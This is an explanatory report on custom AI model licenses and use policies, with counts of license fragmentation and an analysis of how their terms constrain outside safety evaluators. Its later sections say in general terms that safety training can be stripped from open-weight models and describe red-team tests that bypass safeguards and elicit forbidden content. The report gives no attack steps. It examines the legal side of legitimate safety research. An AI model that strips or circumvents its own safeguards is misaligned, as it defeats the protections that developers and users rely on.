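# How the spread of custom AI model licenses affects accountability, auditing and safety research

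## What is a model license, and which terms bind an outside researcher?

A model license is a legal text in which an AI developer sets out who may use a model, for which purposes, and on what conditions a user may change it or pass it on. Many developers choose a standard license, one that many publishers use unchanged, such as the software licenses MIT and Apache 2.0. Others write a custom license for their own models, such as the Llama 4 Community License, which accompanies Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* (2025).

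These texts affect the companies that build products on the models, and also the universities, nonprofits, testing firms and government institutes that examine models they did not make. These independent evaluators measure what a model can do, attack it to find flaws, and build filters and other safety tools from it. Whether they may do this work and share the results depends partly on terms written by the model's developer.

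### What a developer licenses

A trained model comes with weights, the code that runs it, documentation, and sometimes the code that trained it. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training produces, and they carry nearly everything the model has learned. Meta calls all of these parts "Llama Materials" and licenses them under one set of conditions. A developer can also license the parts separately. In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) give the example of a developer who restricts how people use a model but releases the source code under an ordinary open source license. Many developers also add an output clause, which limits what users may do with the text or data the model produces, especially whether they may use it to train other models.

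The kind of document that governs a model's use depends on how people access the model. Users download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines under a license. A hosted model runs on the servers of its developer or a cloud company, and users agree to terms of service to access it.

A license or terms of service may include or refer to an acceptable use policy, which is a list of forbidden uses. This gives the policy legal force, so an evaluator who disregards it may be in breach. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected such policies from 30 developers. A single prohibition inside a license, such as a ban on spreading disinformation, is called a behavioral-use clause. Model cards, which developers publish to describe their models, often list "out-of-scope" uses too, but Klyman points out that they are not enforceable contracts.

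Sometimes a model's license does not mention the developer's usage policy. Alibaba releases most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and has separately published a usage policy for them. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that neither the model cards nor the license terms mention that policy. They doubt that mentioning it would help much, because Apache 2.0 grants broad, unconditional rights and lists its conditions for redistribution exhaustively, which leaves no room for a separate list of forbidden uses. A researcher who downloads one of these models has fair grounds to treat the policy as advice.

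### What two researchers have agreed to

Suppose a researcher wants to test Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model released in April 2025. She accepts three documents before she downloads it from Hugging Face, a large public repository of models.

The repository's own terms are the least conspicuous. Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) apply to everyone who uses the site, and they make downloaded content subject to "these Terms and/or the terms accompanying such Content". Hugging Face intends content to remain under any "reasonable and customary license" that comes with it, and gives open source licenses as the example. It does not specify whether a custom license counts.

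Then comes the Llama 4 Community License. Meta has put the model behind an access form that asks for her full legal name, date of birth and organization. As Hugging Face's *Gated models* explains, a developer who sets up such a gate receives each applicant's username and email address and can block anyone's access at any time, without notice. She becomes bound by clicking "I Accept", or simply by using any part of the materials. Meta lets her run, copy, modify and distribute the model free of charge. If she publishes a modified version, she must attach a copy of the license and display the words "Built with Llama". She must also indemnify Meta, which means covering the cost of claims that third parties bring over her use. If she breaches any term, Meta may end the agreement, and she must then delete the model. (Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission, which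 is unlikely to trouble her.)

The license also incorporates Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), so she has accepted that as well. The policy bans any action to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", which seems close to what her job involves. Near the end, it withholds the license's basic grant of rights for every multimodal Llama 4 model from individuals who live in the European Union and companies based there. This exclusion, which does not appear in the license itself, covers the whole Llama 4 family, since Meta describes all of it as multimodal. If she lives in Lyon, the license gives her no right to use the model, although it names an Irish company as Meta's contracting party for people in her position.

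A second researcher tests Claude, a hosted model, by sending prompts through Anthropic's programming interface. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* take effect when he first consents or first gets access, whichever comes earlier. By accepting them he also accepts:

- the Usage Policy, which is Anthropic's acceptable use policy
- the Supported Regions Policy, on the countries where Anthropic offers its services
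- the Service Specific Terms
- a data processing addendum

He may not reverse engineer the service or use it to build a competing product or train competing models. Anthropic can ask him to verify his identity and explain his use, can suspend his access if it reasonably believes he has broken the rules, and can change most terms with 30 days' notice. OpenAI's May 2025 *Services Agreement* has a similar structure and also forbids customers from bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations".

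The terms that apply also depend on how someone reaches the model. If he had typed his prompts into the Claude website under a personal account, Anthropic's consumer terms would have applied instead. The developer's rules still apply when access is through a cloud company. For example, Anthropic's March 2024 terms for customers who reached Claude through Google's Vertex service incorporated its acceptable use policy (Anthropic, 2024).

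### Copyright and contract

A developer can rest its terms on copyright, on contract, or on both, and the difference decides whom the terms reach.

Copyright gives the owner of a work control over copying and adapting it. A copyright license permits these acts on certain conditions, which apply whether or not the user agrees to them. Someone who copies the work outside those conditions infringes, even if they never read the license. Chae and colleagues note that standard open source licenses work this way, as one-sided public grants. A contract, however, binds only the people who agreed to it, and a developer has to be able to show that they did. US courts have generally been skeptical of terms behind a link that the user had no particular reason to notice.

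The copyright basis for licensing weights is shaky, because copyright protects human expression and no human writes the weights. "It's basically data at that point," Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation told TechTarget's *A legal minefield*. The legal guide Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* considers trained weights unlikely to be copyrightable in the United States, where developers in practice rely on contract and trade secret law. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* raises the possible counterargument that compiled software is also a mass of numbers no human can read, so this form alone need not rule out protection. The counterargument seems weaker on authorship, since compiled software comes from source code that a person wrote.

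European law may offer another legal basis for licensing weights. It recognizes a separate right that protects investment in a database, and *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) argues that weights could qualify for it. The United States has no such right. Chae and colleagues (2026) found no settled precedent on whether copyright protects weights. Developers' terms are cautious about which rights exist. Meta licenses its "intellectual property or other rights" in Llama, and Anthropic and OpenAI assign to customers their rights in outputs "if any".

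Suppose a researcher gets a copy of Llama from a colleague and has never seen Meta's access form. If copyright covers the weights, she needs a license to copy them, and its conditions apply to her. If it does not, Meta would have to show that she agreed to the terms. Under the license, using the model counts as agreement, but a court might first ask whether she had notice of those terms.

Even someone who clicked to accept a model's terms may not be bound by all of them. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that courts in some jurisdictions will refuse to enforce a contract term that forbids copying that copyright law allows. They also observe that terms of service don't carry over to people who get a model's outputs from someone else. If a user posts outputs online and a stranger trains a model on them, the stranger never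 agreed to the terms.

The legal status of model weights hardly matters to a researcher who uses a hosted model. Researchers in this position never receive the weights, they accepted the company's terms to get an account, and the company can close that account without going to court.

People who download models still face legal risk if they ignore the terms, even though the law is unsettled. Klyman expects companies to comply with the use policies of open-weight models because of that risk, even where enforcement looks doubtful, and a university's lawyers may well reason the same way. So the uncertainty probably constrains careful institutions more than it constrains people who intend harm.

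### Derivative models and terms that conflict

Researchers usually fine-tune a model (train it further on new data), merge it with other models, or use its answers to train a smaller one. The result is a derivative model, a term some licenses extend to models trained only on another model's outputs. Chae and colleagues describe the boundary of what counts as a derivative as much less clear than in software, where words like "modification" and "linking" have fairly definite meanings.

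Developers control derivatives mainly through flow-down clauses, which require anyone who passes a model on to impose the same terms on the recipient. The 2023 Llama 2 license, reproduced in the ScanCode LicenseDB catalogue, required anyone who distributed the model or a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. The Llama 4 license keeps that requirement. It also requires anyone who distributes a model trained or improved using Llama's outputs to begin that model's name with "Llama".

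When a piece of work draws on two models, or on a model and someone else's code, two sets of license terms can apply to it. Often the work can meet both. If one license forbids medical advice and the other forbids military use, the work can avoid both uses, and McDuff and colleagues expect that combined works will mostly have to meet the stricter list. Licenses are harder to combine when they are incompatible, meaning that one work cannot meet both sets of conditions. McDuff and colleagues give the example of the GPL, a software license under which anyone who distributes a modified program must keep it under the GPL and may add no further restrictions. OpenRAIL, a family of AI licenses, requires anyone who passes a model on to keep its use restrictions. A developer whose project depends on GPL code may therefore be unable to release it under an OpenRAIL license.

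License fragmentation is the coexistence of many custom licenses whose terms differ or conflict. Some problems with licenses would remain even if every developer used the same terms. A clause that forbids bypassing safety measures would obstruct an evaluator just as much, and a vague clause would be no clearer. Terms that everyone ignores are a separate problem, because an auditor cannot rely on them to establish who promised what.

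### How bespoke licenses arose

The established software licenses place no limits on use, and the Open Source Definition, the standard by which the Open Source Initiative approves licenses, forbids such limits. A research team with concerns about releasing its model therefore had to release it without restrictions, withhold it, or pay lawyers to write a new license. In 2018 researchers proposed the Responsible AI License (RAIL), which lets others reuse a model but forbids listed harmful uses. Two prominent models released in 2022 adopted this kind of license. They were BLOOM, a multilingual language model from the international BigScience collaboration, and the image generator Stable Diffusion. McDuff and colleagues found that the share of RAIL licenses among licensed repositories on Hugging Face rose from 1% in September 2022 to 24% in January 2024.

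In 2023 Meta released Llama 2 under its own license, which shared some use restrictions with the RAIL family and added commercial conditions that RAIL lacked. The makers of the Falcon models, in the United Arab Emirates, published another variant with fewer prohibitions, and 01.ai and DeepSeek in China also wrote their own licenses. By August 2026 the law firm Cooley, in *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), was warning businesses that open-weight licenses were "increasingly customized". Some developers have moved toward standard licenses, however. DeepSeek has released more recent models under the MIT license, and the chip maker Nvidia has replaced its custom terms with OpenMDW, a standard license from the Linux Foundation.

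McDuff and colleagues interviewed four developers who had released work under responsible AI licenses. One felt that the existing open source licenses "didn't perfectly match our mission". A roboticist wanted a ban on harming people and property, which other licenses lacked. Another decided against altering an existing license because users would struggle to tell the versions apart.

### Why developers write their own terms

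Developers most readily justify these terms as a way to prevent misuse, and that reason deserves to be taken seriously. Henderson and Lemley doubt that the terms are enforceable but accept that developers have few other tools. Users can get around technical safeguards, and no known method reliably stops someone from modifying a model to cause harm once its weights are public.

Developers also use these terms to protect themselves. More than 40 of the 127 kinds of prohibited use that Klyman identified concern content that may be illegal, and an indemnity like Meta's shifts the cost of third-party claims from the developer to the user. Twenty-six of the 30 policies ban misinformation or disinformation, while 21 explicitly ban child sexual abuse material. Klyman takes this as a sign that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to an assessment of harm.

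Klyman found that 22 of the 30 developers also forbid users to train models on the outputs or to build a competing service. Henderson and Lemley are critical of these terms because the same companies trained their models on material scraped from others. Commercial interest can also loosen terms. In July 2024, Meta began to let users train other models on the outputs of Llama 3.1, and Klyman suggests it may have done so to win market share.

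Some of the other terms come from regulation. Baidu's and DeepSeek's policies prohibit "subverting state power", a phrase from Chinese safety requirements for generative AI. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers to include a contract term that licensees keep a model's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. A developer that learns a licensee has removed this ability must revoke the license within 96 hours. Meta does not say why it excludes Europeans from the Llama 4 license, but the obvious guess is that it wants to limit its exposure to EU rules.

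Some developers who release models purely for research attach no use policy. One reason Klyman gives is that restrictions could deter outsiders from attacking the model to find its weaknesses.

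## How many different licenses are there, and how much do they differ?

An outside researcher can encounter several licenses in a single study. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a research paper, tested seven open-weight models that came with four sets of terms, according to its appendix. Mistral 7B and three Qwen2.5 models use Apache 2.0, but a smaller Qwen2.5 model has a research license that prohibits commercial use. Llama 3.1 8B has Meta's community license. Google releases the code for Gemma 2 under Apache 2.0 and the weights under its own terms. Anyone who passes on a modified version of these models has to check the base model's terms, because models in the same family can have different licenses.

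How typical this is depends on what is counted. Most researchers have counted repositories, the pages on which people publish models on Hugging Face. A leading developer's new model and a hobbyist's altered copy of it each count once. Counting downloads gives more weight to popular models. Counting model families, such as Llama or Qwen, best reflects the situation of an evaluator who wants to compare the main developers' models.

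### Distinct license texts

Oderinwale, Atkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Representing license permissiveness with partial orders*, tried to collect every license in use. They began with the 747 licenses in SPDX, a standard index that consists mostly of software licenses, and added 1,479 other license names from Hugging Face model cards. They could find texts for only 249 of the added names. Across the whole collection, 83 texts were exact duplicates, so model publishers use between 166 and 249 distinct texts that SPDX lacks. Users have no obvious way to look up the terms for the other 1,230 names, some of which may be misspellings or private labels.

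Most of these texts are rare. Eleven licenses account for 90% of the 637,980 models that declared one.

Many of the license texts also have much the same effect. Oderinwale and colleagues described 843 licenses by 13 features, such as whether a license requires attribution or allows commercial use, and found only 99 combinations. But the features come from older classifications of software licenses, and none covers a ban on disinformation, a limit on training with a model's outputs, or a rule against bypassing safety measures. Two AI licenses that match on all 13 features may therefore restrict an evaluator very differently.

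The same researchers had language models compare every pair of the 93 licenses in Hugging Face's menu, 4,278 pairs in all. One license counts as more permissive than another if it allows everything the other allows and more. In 838 pairs, about a fifth, the comparison gave no clear order. That can happen when each license is stricter on a different point, for example when one forbids commercial use and the other requires that modified versions keep the same license. A researcher who works with both can't meet the terms of both by following only one of them.

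### Counts by repository

McDuff and colleagues made their first count of licenses in January 2024, using the license information that Hugging Face publishes for each repository. They left out repositories without a license. RAIL licenses were the second most common, after Apache 2.0.

That result is weaker evidence of fragmentation than it might seem. Image generators were the most common type of model under these licenses, which McDuff and colleagues attribute to Stable Diffusion. Thousands of people published modified versions of that model and kept its license. Repositories that share one restrictive license are not fragmented, though its terms may still hinder researchers.

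Some of the same researchers repeated the count in 2025, after the platform had grown quickly. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) covered 1,704,180 repositories, of which almost 650,000 had a license. Two later counts came from RedMonk, a software industry analyst firm, in *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026), and from Oderinwale and colleagues.

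| Count | Date | Repositories | Share with no license | Among those with a license |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDuff and colleagues | January 2024 | 174,163, all licensed | not counted | Apache 38.1%, RAIL 24.0%, MIT 17.5%, Creative Commons 7.5% |
| McDuff and colleagues | May 2025 | 1.7 million | about 62% | open source licenses 61.5%, licenses with behavioral-use clauses 12.1% |
| RedMonk | May 2026 | about 2.9 million | almost 70% | licenses approved by the Open Source Initiative, over two thirds |
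| Oderinwale and colleagues | July 2026 | 2.95 million | about 78% | 11 licenses cover 90% |

The 2025 percentages must be shares of licensed repositories, although the paper gives them as shares of models. If 61.5% of all 1.7 million repositories had open source licenses, that would be over a million repositories, far more than the number with any license.

On that reading, the share of licensed repositories with behavioral-use clauses halved in 16 months, while their number rose from about 42,000 to nearly 79,000. The real fall in share was probably a little larger, because the 2025 paper groups every license with such clauses under the name RAIL, including Meta's, whereas the 2024 count listed 3,566 Llama 2 repositories separately. Adding them brings the 2024 share to about 26%. McDuff and colleagues describe the adoption of these licenses as increasing, which is true in absolute numbers.

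The share of models with no license is the least certain figure. RedMonk found almost a million licensed models in May 2026, but Oderinwale and colleagues found only about 638,000 less than three months later, on a slightly larger platform. Models don't lose their licenses that quickly, so the most likely explanation is that RedMonk and Oderinwale and colleagues classified vague entries differently, such as models whose publisher chose "other" from the menu. Still, well over half of models had no license in each of the last three counts.

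Models that advertise their openness also often lack a license. For *State of the “Open” AI*, a study supported by the Open Source Initiative, Toscano (2025) searched Hugging Face for models with "open" in their name or description and found about 20,000, a little over 1% of the models on the platform at the time. Nearly 60% of them had no license, and about 23% used Apache 2.0.

A missing license causes a different problem from a conflicting one. Because the copyright status of model weights is unsettled, a researcher who finds no license can't tell whether she is forbidden to copy the model or needs no permission. She also doesn't know which uses the publisher accepts. Having every developer use the same license would not help her if publishers still forgot to attach it.

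### Counts by download

Repository counts consist mostly of models that hardly anyone uses. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) obtained Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025 and dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads, which removed over half the models but only 2.4% of the downloads. About 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026).

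Longpre and colleagues then took the 200 most-downloaded models of each week, 2,875 in total, and had trained annotators record their properties. Licenses with an acceptable use policy covered 14.5% of downloads in 2023 and 9.7% in both 2024 and 2025. Open-use licenses covered 54.1% in 2023 and 55.1% in 2025. These figures show no steep decline in open-use licenses over the years in which Meta, Google and others were introducing their own licenses, although the paper's text describes one. The share of downloads with no documented license grew from 17.3% in the period up to 2022 to 31.2% in 2025, so some heavily downloaded models also lack a documented license.

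Download counts are also distorted because automated software repeatedly downloads some old models. Longpre and colleagues give the example of a popular program for running models that downloads a small Meta model whenever its developers test their code. Old models tend to have older, standard licenses, so these downloads may make licensing look more uniform than it is for people who work with recent models.

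In *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched public code on GitHub for programs that load Hugging Face models, then traced those models to the models and datasets behind them. They found 12,180 programs, 3,988 models and 708 datasets. MIT and Apache 2.0 covered almost half of the collection, and 35.4% had no license. The models had more varied licenses than the programs. Companies more often used their own AI licenses, while individuals more often left the license out (902 cases, compared with 339 for companies).

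Wang and colleagues also read the public discussions about the licensing of these projects. Questions about what a license meant or allowed made up 21.1% of the discussions about models, compared with 3.6% of those about ordinary software. Half of the discussions about models were still unresolved after two years. This suggests that AI licenses confuse readers more than software licenses do, though the evidence is indirect because people ask about unfamiliar terms as well as unclear ones.

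### Counts by model family

Behavioral-use restrictions appear more common when each well-known model family is counted once. In 2025 McDuff and colleagues named nine notable families with such restrictions (BLOOM, StarCoder, Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek, MiniMax-01, Tencent's Hunyuan-large, Falcon and DBRX) and four prominent families without them (Mistral, IBM's Granite, Qwen and Microsoft's Phi). Restrictions therefore appeared on most of the families named, compared with about one in eight licensed repositories. However, the lists are examples, not a survey, and DeepSeek has since moved to the MIT license for newer models.

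An evaluator who compares the main developers needs one model from each family, so she can't avoid the Llama license, even though hundreds of thousands of repositories use Apache 2.0.

Chae and colleagues looked at the top 500 models in 2026 and found that 61.4% had what they class as permissive licenses, while 21.2% had custom licenses that include a use policy or, in Gemma's case, come with a separate one. These categories also don't quite separate custom licenses from standard ones. The permissive group includes 10 models under Nvidia's own license and one under a license for Falcon 2, both custom licenses with few restrictions. The restricted group includes RAIL licenses that many publishers share. Apache 2.0 and MIT, the two most common standard licenses, together cover 286 of the 500 models, or 57%.

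### What the licenses forbid

The 2024 study by McDuff and colleagues is also the main attempt to classify behavioral-use clauses. The team took 77 clauses from seven licenses, including those for BLOOM, Llama 2 and Falcon, the Allen Institute for AI's ImpACT license, and the license for GRID, a robotics platform. Two researchers coded the clauses independently, and the team consolidated the results into 22 types under the headings of discrimination, disinformation, law, privacy, health, military use and "other".

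Almost all of the seven licenses forbid discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, and most address privacy. Only some ban medical or military uses. Falcon's list of banned uses is short, while the OpenRAIL and ImpACT lists are much longer.

The count of 22 types is partly a judgment call and shouldn't be given much weight. Two of the types concern activities that risk death or bodily harm, and harassment appears under two headings. Someone else could reasonably have counted 18 types or 30.

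The exact wording of a restriction can matter more to a researcher than its type. One of the medical clauses bans clinical advice from a system without accreditation but exempts internal research with independent oversight. A military clause, by contrast, forbids surveillance "including any research related to military surveillance". In a tally of topics, both would count simply as restrictions.

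Licenses that forbid similar uses can differ in their other conditions. The AI Pubs license allows only research use. The version of the ImpACT license for high-risk material forbids derivative models, which would stop a safety researcher from fine-tuning the model to see whether its safeguards survive. Neither condition appears among the 22 types.

McDuff and colleagues interviewed four developers who had all already chosen such licenses, so their answers can't show how common their reasons are. One said licensing was "not our expertise", and others liked the idea of making a license by ticking boxes.

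The researchers built such a tool, which lets users add any of 15 optional clauses to 10 mandatory ones. Between March 2024 and May 2025, people used it to make 308 licenses, not counting obvious tests. The tool was meant to standardize customization, so that two licenses banning malware, for example, would word the ban the same way. Shared wording makes licenses easier to compare, but their conditions can still differ, because the 15 optional clauses allow 32,768 combinations even before users choose between research, proprietary and open versions.

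Licenses that developers wrote for themselves overlap somewhat in wording. McDuff and colleagues measured how many pairs of adjacent words the use clauses of several licenses had in common. Some licenses were nearly identical, and most shared at least 10% of their word pairs with at least one other. The remaining differences may or may not matter. For example, BLOOM's license forbids users to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others", while Llama's forbids them to promote or facilitate harassment, abuse, threats or bullying. A researcher who generates insults to train a filter would probably worry about both clauses. Only BLOOM's mentions disparagement, and a lawyer would have to judge whether that adds anything.

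### Thirty policies and 127 prohibitions

Klyman compared acceptable use policies in finer detail. He listed every distinct use prohibited by any of his 30 policies, as they stood in April 2024, and checked each policy against the full list. He recorded the results in a grid of 30 developers by 127 prohibited uses, with a 1 where a policy explicitly names the use and a 0 where it doesn't.

Anthropic's policy named 69 of the 127 uses. Cohere and OpenAI named 46 each, and Meta and Stability AI 44 each. 01.ai, the US company Together, and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which makes Falcon, named the fewest, with 11, 7 and 6. Developers of open-weight models named slightly more uses on average than developers of closed ones, 24.5 against 20. Klyman suggests that many open-weight developers borrowed the long lists in RAIL licenses, and that adding a prohibition has little downside for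 a developer who can't enforce it anyway.

A policy that lists few prohibitions isn't necessarily lenient. All 30 policies forbid illegal content, so TII's six entries may cover many of the crimes that Anthropic lists individually. The policies differ more clearly on uses that are usually legal. Nine developers restricted political uses such as campaigning and lobbying, but Amazon, Google and Meta did not. Seven had explicit rules on weapons, and four had explicit rules on content that encourages eating disorders. A researcher who has several models write campaign messages to measure their persuasiveness may therefore come close to violating some policies while clearly complying with others.

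Some entries also group bans that differ in scope. AI21 Labs banned misinformation outright, for example, while TII banned only verifiable falsehoods spread with intent to harm.

Klyman then gave each pair of developers a similarity score. If two policies both prohibit *a* of the uses, and neither prohibits another *d* of them, the score is

(*a* + *d*) / 127.

This is a rate of agreement, which statisticians call the simple matching coefficient, though he calls it a correlation. A score of 1 means two policies name exactly the same uses.

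This measure is weak because it counts two developers as agreeing on every use that neither mentions. Together has 7 prohibitions and TII has 6. If they had none in common, they would disagree on 13 uses and agree on the other 114, for a score of 114/127, or about 0.90. Klyman reports that these two developers have highly similar policies, but with lists this short, the formula would produce a high score whatever the lists contained.

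Conversely, a long list can score low against a short one even when anyone who obeys the long list would also obey the short one. If all 7 of Together's prohibitions were among Anthropic's 69, the two policies would still differ on 62 of the 127 uses, so their score couldn't exceed 65/127, or 0.51.

When neither policy mentions a use, that similarity matters to a user who wants to do it. But the number of such uses depends on which other developers are in the sample. If Klyman had included one more developer with 20 prohibitions that nobody else had, the score for two short lists with nothing in common would have risen to 0.91, even though neither list had changed. The Jaccard index avoids this by dividing the number of uses that both policies prohibit by the number that at least one prohibits, so two lists with nothing in common score 0. It would still give low scores to policies of very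 different lengths, since Anthropic and Together could score no more than 7/69, or 0.10.

Some of Klyman's results hold despite these objections. He found that Anthropic's policy scored below 0.6 against each of six other developers whose models Amazon's cloud service distributes, including Meta. Anthropic's list had 69 prohibitions and Meta's had 44, so the two could have scored as high as 0.80. A score below 0.6 means that they differed on at least 51 uses and shared at most 31 prohibitions. At least 13 of Meta's prohibitions were therefore missing from Anthropic's list, and a researcher who followed Anthropic's policy could still have violated Meta's.

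Klyman gave a prohibition its own entry unless the wording was nearly identical to an existing one, so some of the 13 may have had close equivalents in Anthropic's policy. He counted 127 prohibitions where McDuff and colleagues had 22 types, partly because he sorted clauses more finely and partly because he covered more developers.

### Is the variety growing?

The number of license texts is almost certainly growing. Toscano saw custom licenses becoming more popular, and RedMonk noted several new ones, some of which it said were self-evidently not written by professionals. Some developers have also started to modify standard licenses. Certain Kimi and Mistral models use a "Modified MIT License", which RedMonk considers neither MIT nor open source because of its added conditions.

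The share of widely used models under custom or restrictive terms has probably shrunk since 2023. The best evidence is the fall that Longpre and colleagues measured in downloads under acceptable use policies. The moves by DeepSeek and Nvidia to standard licenses also support this. In 2026, the Open Source Initiative found that five of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) had licenses it approves. That sample is small, and the report ranks models by their traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Longpre and colleagues had rejected OpenRouter's data because its users and selection of models are too limited.

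A firmer answer would need the same count of leading models, repeated every year, with a comparison of what their licenses say. The existing studies use different samples and different categories, and almost a third of downloads in Longpre and colleagues' sample involve no documented license at all. Labels also miss changes in content. Toscano points out that the licenses for DeepSeek and Grok models often link to use policies on other pages, which the developer can rewrite while the license keeps its name. (Some labels are simply wrong, such as Apache 2.0 on a model trained with Llama.)

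The repository and download counts also leave out hosted models, whose terms of service aren't part of the movement toward standard licenses. Klyman's grid includes these models, but only as of April 2024.

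## Do open-weight licenses allow safety testing and comparison between models?

Open-weight licenses usually allow anyone to run a model and report its score. Safety testing requires broader permission, because an evaluator may need to break the model's safeguards, get it to produce content the license forbids, publish how she did it, and keep the weights long enough for others to check her result. She also needs a license that applies where she works.

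*Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) tested 29 versions of open-weight models on Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out who is lying. Its appendix lists the models' licenses, which include Apache 2.0, MIT, Meta's Llama 3 license and an Nvidia license. The researchers concluded that all of them permit academic benchmarking that only involves running the models. This is their own reading, but the license texts seem to support it. They also noted that OpenAI's gpt-oss models come with a usage policy against generating harmful content. The study had no need to generate such content, so it is an easier case than the many safety evaluations that do.

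The main custom licenses contain no exemption for research or safety testing, so evaluators must follow the same general terms as other users. This is true of Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), the *Hunyuan Community License Agreement* (2025) from the Chinese technology company Tencent, and Nvidia's two most recent custom licenses.

### Territorial exclusions

Tencent's September 2025 license for an image generator opens with a statement in capitals that it does not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. It grants rights only in the rest of the world, defined as the "Territory", and the first forbidden use in its acceptable use policy is use outside the Territory. Tencent's January 2025 license for a 3D model has the same exclusion. The European Open Source AI Index's *Hunyuan* (2026) page lists a text model, Hunyuan-7B, under the Hunyuan license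 too.

Meta's exclusion covers only the EU and only multimodal models, which include all of Llama 4. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, someone who lives in Paris and works for a company based outside the EU may use the models for her job, but not for her own purposes. EU residents may also use finished products that contain the models.

Tencent's exclusion depends on where someone uses the model, while Meta's depends on who holds the license. A researcher from Seoul could use Hunyuan on a visit to Tokyo, but a self-employed researcher who lives in Paris would still have no right to use Llama 4 on a visit to London. If a researcher in London runs Hunyuan on a rented server in Virginia, it is less clear where she "uses" it.

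It is also unclear whether Meta's policy excludes public universities in the EU. The policy excludes individuals who live in the EU and companies based there, and a French state university is not obviously a company. The license lets an employee accept on her employer's behalf, so she could argue that the university is the licensee and that the exclusion doesn't apply to it. Meta's FAQ does not address this argument, and a university's lawyers would probably be reluctant to rely on it.

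Downloads can also be blocked by location. When Meta released Llama 3.2, its first multimodal Llama family, *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*, a post by the blogger Durner, recorded a notice on Hugging Face that Meta had "disallowed access to this model in the EU". Such a block doesn't match the license, because an American company's employee in Paris has permission to use the model but may have to get the files from a colleague abroad.

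At least one study has left out models for this reason. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), which compared people and models on categories of objects in Italian, included a small text version of Llama 3.2 but not the multimodal versions, because they were not accessible in the EU. It was not a safety study, but a European safety evaluator would have had the same problem.

Meta has explained the exclusion outside the license. Before the first multimodal release, a spokesperson blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment," according to Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model*. For Llama 4, Meta cited uncertainty about the EU's AI Act, according to The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama-4 models, leaves EU out in the cold*.

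Data protection law may matter more than the AI Act. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a GovAI study of 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic up to May 2026, found that Meta had delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK, the highest overall rate of the four companies. GovAI considers data protection the main regulatory barrier and found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays. If either law explains Meta's decisions, the company was not trying to avoid scrutiny by evaluators, and their loss of access is a side effect.

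### Bans on bypassing safeguards

Evaluators attack the safeguards of open-weight models because other people can attack them too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), someone with the weights can fine-tune a model for harmful purposes, delete code that blocks harmful uses, or undo earlier safety training. Evaluators who leave the safeguards in place therefore learn little about what a determined attacker could get from the model.

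Meta's policy bans both circumventing safety measures and helping others do so, which could include publishing working attack code for research. The policy also forbids using Llama 4 to interact with third-party tools or models "designed to generate unlawful content". Evaluators often use one model to write attacks on another, and this clause might cover software built to extract illegal instructions.

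Tencent forbids using its models to "override or circumvent the safety guardrails and safeguards We have put in place". Unlike Meta's policy, this clause does not mention facilitation, so a researcher who only describes an attack is slightly less likely to violate it.

Both clauses forbid the act of bypassing safeguards, and an evaluator who runs a bypass test does intend to get past them. The evaluator's lawyer could still argue that the clauses target people who strip the safeguards from a product, not testers who remove them in a closed lab. The drafters may well have meant this, but the clauses as written don't make that distinction.

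Nvidia has rewritten its guardrail clause twice. An earlier version of its Open Model License automatically ended a user's rights if the user bypassed, disabled or weakened any guardrail in the model. The October 2025 version, Nvidia's *Open Model License Agreement* (2025), ends them only if the user does this "without a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". That exception allows a company to replace Nvidia's filter with its own. An evaluator who wants to test the model without any filter would have to argue that some other precaution counts, such as keeping the model on a computer that only her team can access. The license's definition of a guardrail does include security and authentication mechanisms, but restricting access to a computer is not very similar to training a model to refuse requests.

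In April 2026, Nvidia's *Open Model Agreement* (2026) dropped the clause, and it has no acceptable use policy either. The Linux Foundation (2026) then announced that Nvidia would use the standard OpenMDW license for future releases in four model families. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* (2026), released that August, uses this license. Some older models are still under the old terms. For example, the Werewolf study lists Nemotron Nano 2 under the Open Model License.

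### Eliciting forbidden content

Safety testers often ask a model for harmful content to see whether it complies. This can break the license if a clause forbids generating such content, but may not if the clause forbids only harmful purposes.

Tencent bans malware intended "for the purpose of harming electronic systems". A tester who gets the model to write a virus, records the result and deletes the file has no such purpose. Meta bans users from generating malicious code for any purpose, so the same test probably breaches the Llama 4 policy.

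Meta is more accommodating on disinformation. Its ban appears under a heading about intentionally deceiving others, and the FAQ defines disinformation as false or inaccurate information that is intended to mislead or does mislead, so a fake news story that stays in the lab probably doesn't count. Tencent bans false information only when it is used to harm others or influence elections, which also leaves room for tests. But Tencent also forbids uses that disrespect the "social ethics and moral standards of other countries or regions", and a test set of religious insults would almost inevitably do that.

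Testers remain subject to the law under every license. Apache 2.0, for example, does not forbid any particular content, but it gives no legal protection to a tester who produces images of child abuse.

### Publishing results

Some commercial database vendors forbid customers from publishing benchmark results. The Llama 4 license and the two Nvidia licenses contain no such clause.

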